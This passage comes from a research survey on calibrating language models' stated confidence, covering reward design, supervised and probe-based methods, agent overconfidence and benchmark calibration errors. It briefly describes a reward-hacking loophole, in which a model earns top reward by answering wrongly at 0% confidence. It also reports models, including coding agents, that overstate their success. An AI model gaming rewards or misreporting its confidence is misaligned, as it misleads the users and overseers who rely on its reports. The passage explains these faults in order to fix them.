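If a reward depends only on calibration, a model can earn the highest possible reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevented this by generating the answer first and training only the confidence that followed. *SaySelf* left this possible, although the accuracy of the trained Mistral model did not collapse.

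Fixing the answer is inconvenient for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning to get more answers right, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, kept this reward and subtracted the Brier loss:

reward = z − (c − z)².

At 90% confidence, the reward is 1 − (0.9 − 1)² = 0.99 for a right answer and 0 − (0.9 − 0)² = −0.81 for a wrong one. The table compares this reward with the others. Its log score values are before rescaling and without the cap.

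| Reward | Right at 90% | Wrong at 90% | Right at 100% | Wrong at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − 2(z − c)² | 0.98 | −0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| Log score | −0.11 | −2.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 0.99 | −0.81 | 1 | 0 |

The loophole in the second and third rewards is that they give a wrong answer at 0% confidence as much as a right answer at 100%. The last reward does not have this loophole. Its average value is p² − (c − p)², where p is the answer's chance of being right and c is the confidence the model states. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.27 if the model states 90% and 0.36 if it states 60%. If the model finds an answer with an 80% chance and states 80%, the average is 0.64. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

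This argument fails if the log score replaces the Brier loss. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would then earn 0.5 + log 0.5 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero earned by a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that a correctness reward can be similarly combined with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are bounded, but the log score's penalties are unbounded.

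The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with a set of paragraphs to consult. In two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They also tested the model on six datasets it had not been trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
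|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained on correctness alone seems to have stated about 100% confidence every time, since its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50. Training with the combined reward barely reduced accuracy and made the model's stated confidence much better. The separate classifier nearly matched the combined reward on HotpotQA but did worse on unfamiliar questions, and it required a second model of the same size. Even with the combined reward, ECE on unfamiliar questions was still large, at 0.21. On those questions, the model could also give high confidence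 to several contradictory answers when the researchers sampled it repeatedly.

The trained model wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a percentage, but the reward improved its calibration more than the analysis did. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its replies became less than half as long. When they asked the model trained on correctness alone to write the same analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

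Training on mathematics problems gave similar results, with an ECE of 0.10 compared with 0.26 when training for correctness alone. Showing the model 500 example analyses before this training improved calibration further, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

### A loss over every percentage

Reinforcement learning scores one sampled percentage at a time. *ConfTuner* instead uses the probabilities that the model assigns to all 101 whole percentages from 0 to 100 at the point where it is about to write one. The loss is the Brier loss of each percentage, weighted by its probability:

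loss = q₀(z − 0)² + q₁(z − 0.01)² + … + q₁₀₀(z − 1)²,

where qᵢ is the probability of writing i%. Suppose the model would write "90" with probability 0.7 and "40" with probability 0.3. If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615. If it is right, the loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.115. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to the true chance of being right.

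The training needs one answer and one verdict per question, rather than the 100 samples used in *SaySelf*. The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and on four other datasets covering school mathematics, trivia, multi-step yes-or-no questions and common misconceptions.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE: before | HotpotQA ECE: after | Average ECE, five datasets: before | Average ECE, five datasets: after |
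|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.277 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.378 | 0.287 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.439 | 0.188 |

For all three models, the average was lower than with *SaySelf* or LACIE, which trains with a simulated listener. But Qwen's confidence on HotpotQA was still off by an average of 42 points after training, which shows that training may not reach the optimum even when the loss has the right one.

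The Llama, Qwen and Ministral models were trained on confidence expressed as percentages. When the researchers asked them to answer "high", "medium" or "low" instead, their ratings still separated right answers from wrong ones better than those of models trained by the other methods.

### When the model always says 95%

Reinforcement learning samples several replies to the same question and makes the ones with higher reward more likely. If every sampled reply states 95% confidence, there is no reply stating 50% to reinforce, even if 50% would be better calibrated.

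*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled ten replies from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B to each of a large set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and most of the wrong answers also had high confidence.

They then trained Qwen3 8B with the combined reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. The ECE fell, but the AUROC did not rise. The model's stated confidence had shifted between a few high values, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

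The mathematics of the training explains why the habit persists. The strength of the push towards a particular percentage is

(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average expected reward).

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 replies out of 100 and 50% in the other one. The expected Brier reward is about −0.45 for stating 95% and −0.25 for stating 50%, so 50% is better. But the push towards 50% is how often the model states it multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average, which is only 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. If the model stated the two figures equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, 25 times as strong.

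The loss in *ConfTuner* has the same property. It covers every percentage without sampling, but how strongly it raises or lowers the probability of each one is still proportional to the model's current probability of writing it. This might help explain the poor result for Qwen, though the experiments did not test this.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning, to get the model to use the whole scale. It brings back labels from repeated answers, but takes account of the verdict on each one. The researchers sample 50 replies to each question and label each reply with

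0.5 × (success rate on the question) + 0.5 × z.

If 30 of the 50 replies are right, the success rate is 60%, so right replies get a label of 80% and wrong replies get 30%. The average label is still 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%).

This alone would not have spread the confidences out, since 61% of the labels were exactly 0% or 100%, so the researchers chose equal numbers of replies for each label. They trained the model on the confidence in every reply but on the reasoning only in the correct ones, so that it could learn to doubt wrong solutions without learning to write them.

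They tested the method with five kinds of reinforcement learning on 16 sets of questions, half of them mathematics and half general reasoning. The table shows two of the five.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: ECE | Mathematics: AUROC | General: ECE | General: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Correctness minus Brier loss | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
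| CalibSFT, then correctness minus Brier loss | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Log score | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| CalibSFT, then log score | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

Starting from CalibSFT improved both measures with all five methods and raised average accuracy by a little over one percentage point. The supervised stage alone lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61 on general questions, which it had not covered, but the reinforcement learning more than made up the loss. Calibration remained much worse on unfamiliar subjects than on mathematics.

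### Long reasoning with one verdict

In one CalibSFT test, the model could write 10,000 tokens of reasoning about a competition problem before it answered. A program compared only the final answer with the official one. The stated confidence referred to that answer, so its meaning was as clear as it would be for a two-word reply to a trivia question.

In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) consider mathematics particularly suitable for research on confidence because its answers are often discrete and easy to check. Rewarding confidence also takes little extra computation there, because training a reasoning model already requires a verdict on every final answer. The reward reuses that verdict and subtracts one squared difference. A biography with 26 claims would need 26 verdicts from a checker that is sometimes wrong, a difficulty that later work on rewarding confidence sentence by sentence has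 to address. The mathematics reward covers only the final answer, so a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number counts as a success.

It is less clear whether long reasoning itself makes stated confidence more accurate. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with chat models built on the same base models, using two sets of factual questions and four of multiple-choice questions. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, against 0.084 and 0.675 for the chat model GLM-4. Higher accuracy does not explain this, because on another set of factual questions GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4 but still had the better ECE and AUROC.

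Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way reasoning models consider alternatives and check their work. They stopped one model at many points in its reasoning and asked for its answer and confidence. Its answer was always Cleisthenes, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Calibration got worse when the researchers removed such passages from the reasoning, and chat models improved when given examples of this style of reasoning in the prompt. However, some of the reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence, so the researchers forced them to start, which may not happen in ordinary use.

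*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite effect, that larger reasoning budgets make models overconfident. The designs differ in ways that might matter. That study varied how much reasoning the prompt asked for and requested the confidence in a separate follow-up message. Yoon and colleagues compared models with different training and had each one assess its confidence as part of its reasoning.

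Even if reasoning improves stated confidence, other signals may be more useful. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on difficult medical, scientific and general questions. They estimated how likely the right answer was to appear among a set of candidates, and measured how close in meaning the model's reasoning was to each candidate just before the reasoning ended. Each of these two signals added independent information in at least 16 of 18 settings, while stated confidence added to them in only six. In the other twelve, stated confidence may still have been informative by itself, but it provided little information beyond the other two signals.

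*CALIBER* (2026) argues that confidence stated before a model starts to reason needs a different training target from confidence stated after it answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it reasons, the best estimate is 60% on every attempt. Once it has an answer, the estimate should be higher for the six correct attempts than for the four wrong ones. The target before reasoning is therefore the model's success rate on the question, and the target afterwards is whether the answer is correct. CalibSFT's labels are an average of the two.

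### Agents asked for their chance of success

An agent's software repair gets a single result from a set of tests, however many steps it took, so ordinary calibration applies, as in the study by King and colleagues. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance of success at different stages of 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. Solutions to such tasks change, on average, 107 lines of code in four files.

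One copy of a model did the work and another estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. Afterwards, it saw the proposed repair. In another version, it was instructed to look for bugs in the repair before giving a probability.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate after the repair | AUROC: before | AUROC: after | AUROC: after looking for bugs |
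|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and none was good at telling successes from failures. Their estimates separated the two slightly better before they saw the repair than after. With 100 tasks, the differences could easily be due to chance, but the direction was the same each time. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair leads a model to give too little weight to the task's difficulty. One model gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. It raised its estimate to 82% after reading the repair, which failed.

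Confidence estimates made during the work fell as it went on, but by almost as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. At that point it was underconfident on average, and its AUROC was 0.52.

Prompting the models to look for bugs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at more than twice the cost per task. For Claude and Gemini, the prompt lowered the estimates more for failed repairs than for successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered both by the same amount, so it only made the model more pessimistic. Rescaling the original estimates to fit the outcomes reduced the ECE to 0.01, but most of the rescaled estimates were probably close to 35%, because the originals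 barely separated successes from failures.

Kaddour and colleagues obtained these estimates by prompting the models, without training them. The rewards used for mathematics would apply unchanged, because tests determine whether an attempt succeeded. But an attempt at a task can take about 15 minutes, so each result takes far more computing time than comparing two numbers.

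## Whether stated confidence reflects what the model knows, 2025–2026

Overconfidence like that of the agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues has two possible explanations. A model may have no good information about whether its work is right, and so mostly imitate the way people talk about confidence, as Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2023. Or it may have that information and fail to use it when it states its confidence. Training or a change inside the model could fix a fault in reporting, but a model that lacks the information has to get it from somewhere else, such as by running tests or looking up sources. Knowing which explanation is right matters even more for long text, which needs a confidence number for every claim.

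### Leading models on a very hard exam

The data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety built Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that each have one checkable answer. The prompt asks the model being tested for a final answer and its confidence, and another model compares the answer with the official one. The exam's calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

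The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures from Scale AI, dated 18 February 2026. The last column adds each model's calibration error to its accuracy. This sum is a rough upper limit on the model's average confidence, because the error is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Upper limit on average confidence |
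|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 89% |

Gemini's calibration error is much lower than Llama's, but Gemini is not necessarily more cautious. A model that stated 90% confidence every time would have an error of 84 points at Llama's accuracy and 44 at Gemini's, so much of the improvement on this exam could come from models getting more answers right.

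By early December 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had reached 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two models had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but errors of 20 and 51. The model with the lower error had an average confidence of at most about 67%, while the other's error was close to what it would get by stating 97% every time. Some developers' models have also become better calibrated from one generation to the next. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, April 2025) reported that these two models had significantly lower errors on the exam than their predecessors.

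The exam probably makes models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if several leading models of the time had got it wrong, which favours questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. Some official answers may also be wrong. According to the wiki article, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in July 2025 that about 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers could be wrong. If a model gives a right answer with 95% confidence and the grader marks it wrong, the model looks severely overconfident. The Center for AI Safety released a cleaned-up version of the exam in September 2026.

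Tao, Yeh and colleagues also found large calibration errors for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models when they collected confidence scores from 0 to 100 on SimpleQA in 2025. To find out why the models are overconfident, researchers have varied how they ask for the confidence and looked at what happens inside the model.

### One answer, three formats

If a model has a single sense of how likely it is to be right, different ways of asking should give similar results. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested this on five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered factual questions and mathematics problems, 500 in each of six sets, and expressed their confidence in three formats:

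- a whole number from 0 to 100;
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea";
- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and a pass earns nothing.

The researchers had decided in advance to say the formats agreed if the rank correlation between each pair was at least 0.60. The correlations were 0.126 between the number and the label, 0.247 between the label and the choice, and −0.069 between the number and the choice.

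The models' choices in the third format were inconsistent with the confidence they stated in the first. A right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses two, and passing scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right therefore scores 3p − 2 points on average, so a model should answer whenever p is above two-thirds. In 13,121 of the 15,000 replies in the first format, the models stated 90% or more, which implies an average score of at least 0.7 points from answering. Yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions in the third format.

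Nearly every number was 90 or above, which left little variation to correlate with the other formats. The low correlations therefore do not mean that the models held three conflicting opinions about each answer. The result is better evidence that the numbers carried little information than that the models had none. It also comes from a single family of small models.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of estimating confidence, including stated confidence, on 11 models, among them GPT-4o. When they reworded the instructions but the answer kept its meaning, most methods gave nearly the same confidence. This does not necessarily contradict the previous finding, because a model that writes 95% beside every answer would pass the test perfectly, and rewording an instruction is a smaller change than replacing a percentage with a choice that has points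 at stake.

### More confidence in its own answers

A chat model receives a conversation as messages labelled as either the user's or the assistant's, where the assistant is the model itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They tried all four options for every question, so the answer in the assistant's message was often one the model would not have chosen.

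The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared in the assistant's message.

| Model | P(True) | Stated percentage | Phrase, converted to a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4 | 8.1 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.4 | 19.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0 | 35.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.2 | 12.1 | 27.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15.8 | 32.1 | 19.8 |
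| Average | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Only the label on the message changed between the two conditions. The answers were identical, so they were equally likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues had found that models judge their own answers less well than they judge a smaller model's, but the answers in that comparison differed. The effect varies widely between models, and the largest model hardly changed its stated percentages. Model size alone does not remove the effect, though, since it was very large in Qwen3 30B.

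As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it. On average this lowered the ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The test favours the remedy because three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would improve calibration. When the chat models chose their own answers to these questions, they were right between 58% and 83% of the time, so the benefit could be smaller in normal use.

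The same experiments indicate that some of the overconfidence comes from chat training. When the researchers asked for a percentage, the ECE averaged 0.39 for the base versions of the six models and 0.61 for the chat versions. The researchers cite earlier work showing that the reward models used in chat training favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. A model trained this way could learn to sound sure without losing whatever information it had about its chance of being right, which is consistent with a fault in reporting.

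### Four signals in one conversation

Confidence can also change when the user replies. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 TriviaQA questions and followed each answer with one of four messages. The user asked again, agreed with the answer, challenged it and suggested a wrong one, or challenged it and supplied the right one. Before and after this message, Tran measured stated confidence, P(True), token probability averaged over the answer, and the output of a probe. The probe was a small classifier that read the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). Tran trained it to predict whether first answers were right, then left it unchanged.

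Accuracy before the second message was 59.5%. The table shows accuracy afterwards and the average change in each signal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| User's second message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Token probability | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Agrees | 56.5% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| Suggests a wrong answer | 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
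| Supplies the right answer | 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

When the user supplied the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 points and stated confidence fell by 15. Stated confidence fell by a similar amount after every message, so it seems to have depended more on the length of the conversation than on its content. P(True) changed strongly only when the user suggested a wrong answer.

Whether calibration seems to improve or worsen also depends on which signal is measured. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while that of token probability rose from 0.23 to 0.41. Stated confidence averaged about 30 points below accuracy both before and after the suggestion, so its lower ECE does not mean that the model had become a better judge. This underconfidence is an exception to the overconfidence that most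 studies find.

On the first answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.564, while the other three signals were all close to 0.85. The model's internals therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did.

But it is unclear what the probe was measuring. On questions the model got wrong both times, the probe's estimate that the answer was right rose by 0.38 when the user asked again. It still rose by 0.32 when Tran tested the probe only on questions it had not been trained on. A probe that predicts correctness fairly well at first may therefore come to measure whether the model is sticking to its answer.

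Most of these details may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B. The probe result also held for Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models when Tran used new questions. Phi-4's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction after all four messages. The disagreement between signals did recur across models. The analysis was also exploratory, since both of Tran's preregistered hypotheses failed.

### A direction that predicts accuracy

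Lin and colleagues found tentative signs in 2022 that GPT-3's embeddings could partly separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) make the much stronger claim that models encode how likely they are to be right but do not use this when stating their confidence. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on mathematics, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions.

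Researchers first gave each model questions without mentioning confidence and recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. They also sampled 50 answers to each question to estimate the model's success rate on it. They then trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that rate. In Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. On new questions, probes of this kind explained up to 55% of the variation in success rates.

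A second probe was trained to predict the confidence that the model would state. Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer (0 means exactly at right angles, and 1 means the same direction). Two randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so the result means that the probes' directions are largely unrelated, but it doesn't show that anything in the model actively separates them. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions and found them about as far apart as random sets.

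Miao and Ungar computed one direction from the difference in activations between high and low confidence, and another from the difference between high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a confidence, the similarity between the two directions reached +0.26. When it also asked for a solution, the directions could oppose each other, with a similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that solving a problem interferes with judging one's chances. However, their prompt asked for the confidence first, and they read the activations before the model had written anything. Written reasoning cannot have caused the effect, so the instruction to solve the problem must have been enough.

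### Steering the number

Miao and Ungar then changed the stated confidence by changing the model's activations, which is known as steering. They asked each question with 11 different notes that encouraged higher or lower confidence. For each question, they subtracted the average activations when the model stated low confidence from the average when it stated high confidence, then averaged these differences over all the questions. Adding a multiple of the result while the model writes its confidence raises the number, and subtracting it lowers it. With Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, steering lowered the average stated confidence from 45% to 18% or raised it to 86%.

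To improve calibration, the method steers the model by a different amount for each question. The accuracy probe estimates the chance that the model answers correctly, say 40%. A curve fitted on other questions then gives the steering strength that produces a stated confidence of 40% on average. The confidence recorded for each question was the mean of 50 generated statements. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

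The probe's estimates were well calibrated, and steering can make a model write a chosen number. But the researchers looked up the estimate and imposed it, so the results do not show that the model has started to use its own estimate. Printing the probe's output beside the answer would give the reader the same information. Steering also requires access to the model's activations and a separate run for the confidence. The experiments covered only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar say it remains open whether larger ones work the same way.

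### Training the model to use what it has

If a model already has information about whether its answers are correct, a little training might teach it to state that information. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, which gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the probabilities of the answer's first token and 0.837 for a probe on the activations at the end of the answer.

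Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other questions and set each question's confidence label by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The preregistered plan used only questions where the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn to repeat errors. This removed nearly all the low labels. After training, AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

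In a step outside the registered plan, Cacioli then put the other questions back, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. It stayed at 0.501 when the labels were shuffled between questions, so practice at writing percentages does not explain the gain. But the trained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Both numbers were far too extreme, since answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time and those given 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy on TriviaQA still dropped, to 49.7%. On MMLU, which the training had not covered, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

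Training by reward gave better calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward equivalent to the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, correctness minus the Brier loss. On factual questions, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% confidence in every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the model had learned to do more than lower its average confidence.

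Guo and colleagues argue that the training sharpened a signal the model already had. Before training, the internal states from which the model writes its confidence pointed to a high number for both right and wrong answers. Afterwards, the states for wrong answers shifted towards low numbers, while the model's representations as a whole changed little. This is consistent with a fault in the last step, where the model turns its internal state into a number. But the training also gave the model thousands of verdicts on its answers, from which it could instead have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

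### Knowing the question or knowing the answer

Probes can read information in small models that the models' stated confidence doesn't convey, which is good evidence of a fault in reporting. Cacioli's and Tran's results, from different models, agree on this. It is less clear how much the probes reveal about self-knowledge, since a probe can do well just by detecting hard questions, as BlenderBot's calibrator seems to have done.

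Ghosh and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing their probes with a simple classifier given only the words in the question, without their order. The probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, which is related to correctness but not the same. In 9 of 11 tests on factual recall, the word classifier did at least as well as a probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. In later layers, the best probe beat the classifier in all 11 tests, usually by 4 to 13 points of AUROC. On school mathematics, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.63, while the best probes reached 0.68 to 0.75. The question's wording therefore explains much of the early signal, but apparently not all of the later signal.

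A confidence score based only on a question's difficulty can't distinguish right from wrong answers to that question, even if it estimates the difficulty perfectly. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions whose chances of a right answer were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, with ten answers to each. One artificial confidence score always equalled the question's chance of success, whatever the answer was. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, which most researchers would consider excellent.

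Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe reads the activations before the model has answered, so its score can only reflect the question, not the particular answer. Their steering therefore shows that a model's internals contain information about which questions it is likely to get right, but not that the model can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one. In a biography, for example, if the model is unsure when someone joined a company, a score based on the question would be the same whether the model wrote 1981 or 1984, even if the year it wrote was wrong.

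Real methods have a similar weakness. Across the 11 models, Xia and colleagues found that most methods barely changed their confidence when the meaning of the answer changed. This supports the view that models have too little information about individual answers, or at least that the methods used to question them extract too little. Probes that read activations after the answer, like Cacioli's best one, could in principle do better, but their AUROCs are calculated across many questions, so they may also depend heavily on how much the questions differ in difficulty.

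Stated confidence might also measure how committed a model is to its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right. Tran describes an experiment by Kumaran in which several models answered a question, stated a confidence, and later decided whether to give the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, whereas adjusted token probabilities tracked correctness. A model can be fully committed to a wrong answer, as Qwen2.5-7B seems to have been when Tran asked it again.

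Outsiders cannot run the experiments on the leading closed models that would decide between these explanations, because they have no access to the activations. Ghosh, Miao and Ungar, and Cacioli all probed models with at most 8 billion parameters. The closest evidence for larger models comes from the two that had the same accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. Since their accuracy was the same, the difference must come from how they set their confidence, but calibration error alone cannot show whether the better-calibrated model gives lower confidence to its wrong answers in particular or to all its answers.

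## A confidence score for each statement, 2025–2026

A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones still needs a way to mark the difference inside a paragraph. Band and colleagues trained for this indirectly, by basing the model's reward on a simulated reader's forecast for one question per paragraph. Other researchers have since used a verdict on every claim or sentence. Their models at first simply admitted doubt, and later ones gave numerical confidence scores.

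### Flagging doubtful claims in words

Language models rarely express uncertainty in long answers, and when they do, it is often about facts they can state correctly. In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to correct both faults in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B by editing the models' own answers. GPT-4o split each answer into atomic claims and checked them against Wikipedia or search results. It then rewrote some of the false claims as statements of uncertainty and joined the claims back into a paragraph. For example, a wrong date of birth became a statement that the model was not sure when the person was born.

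Fine-tuning on these paragraphs taught the models to hedge. To teach them which claims to hedge, Yang and colleagues added preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the better of two replies to the same request. They ranked the version of each paragraph that hedged on false claims first, the unedited answer second, and the version that hedged on true claims and stated false ones without hedging last.

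After training, 65.4% of the claims that Mistral stated flatly in biographies were true, up from 38.8%. False claims fell from 27.9 to 6.5 per biography. The trained model hedged only about six times per biography, so it dropped most of the false claims rather than hedging them. It also dropped about five true claims per biography. On LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, Mistral was already right 86% of the time. Training reduced its false claims by 2.5 per answer and its true claims by 6.6.

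Yang and colleagues counted a hedge as accurate if it was specific and the model got the same fact wrong when asked a short question about it. In biographies, 80.7% of the trained Mistral's hedges were accurate, compared with 76.6% when they only told the original model to hedge. Mistral gets so many biographical facts wrong that even randomly placed hedges would often count as accurate, so LongFact is a better test. There, the figure rose from 29.9% to 54.6%.

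Training also made the hedges more useful. The original models tended to write that they had no detailed information about someone's early life, while the trained ones named the missing fact, such as a birth date, so a reader knows what to look up. Human raters found the answers most helpful when training aimed for hedges in 20% of claims. Helpfulness and fluency fell when the target was 60%.

### The same facts in short and long answers

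Hedging is hard to compare between models because they include different facts when writing about the same subject. One may express doubt about a film's plot and another about its awards. A follow-up paper, *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), fixed the facts in advance. Its benchmark has about 4,000 requests for a paragraph on a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease, and each request lists the facts to include. For *The Godfather*, these include the director, the producer and the release date. More than 20,000 short questions cover the same facts one at a time, with answers from the database Wikidata.

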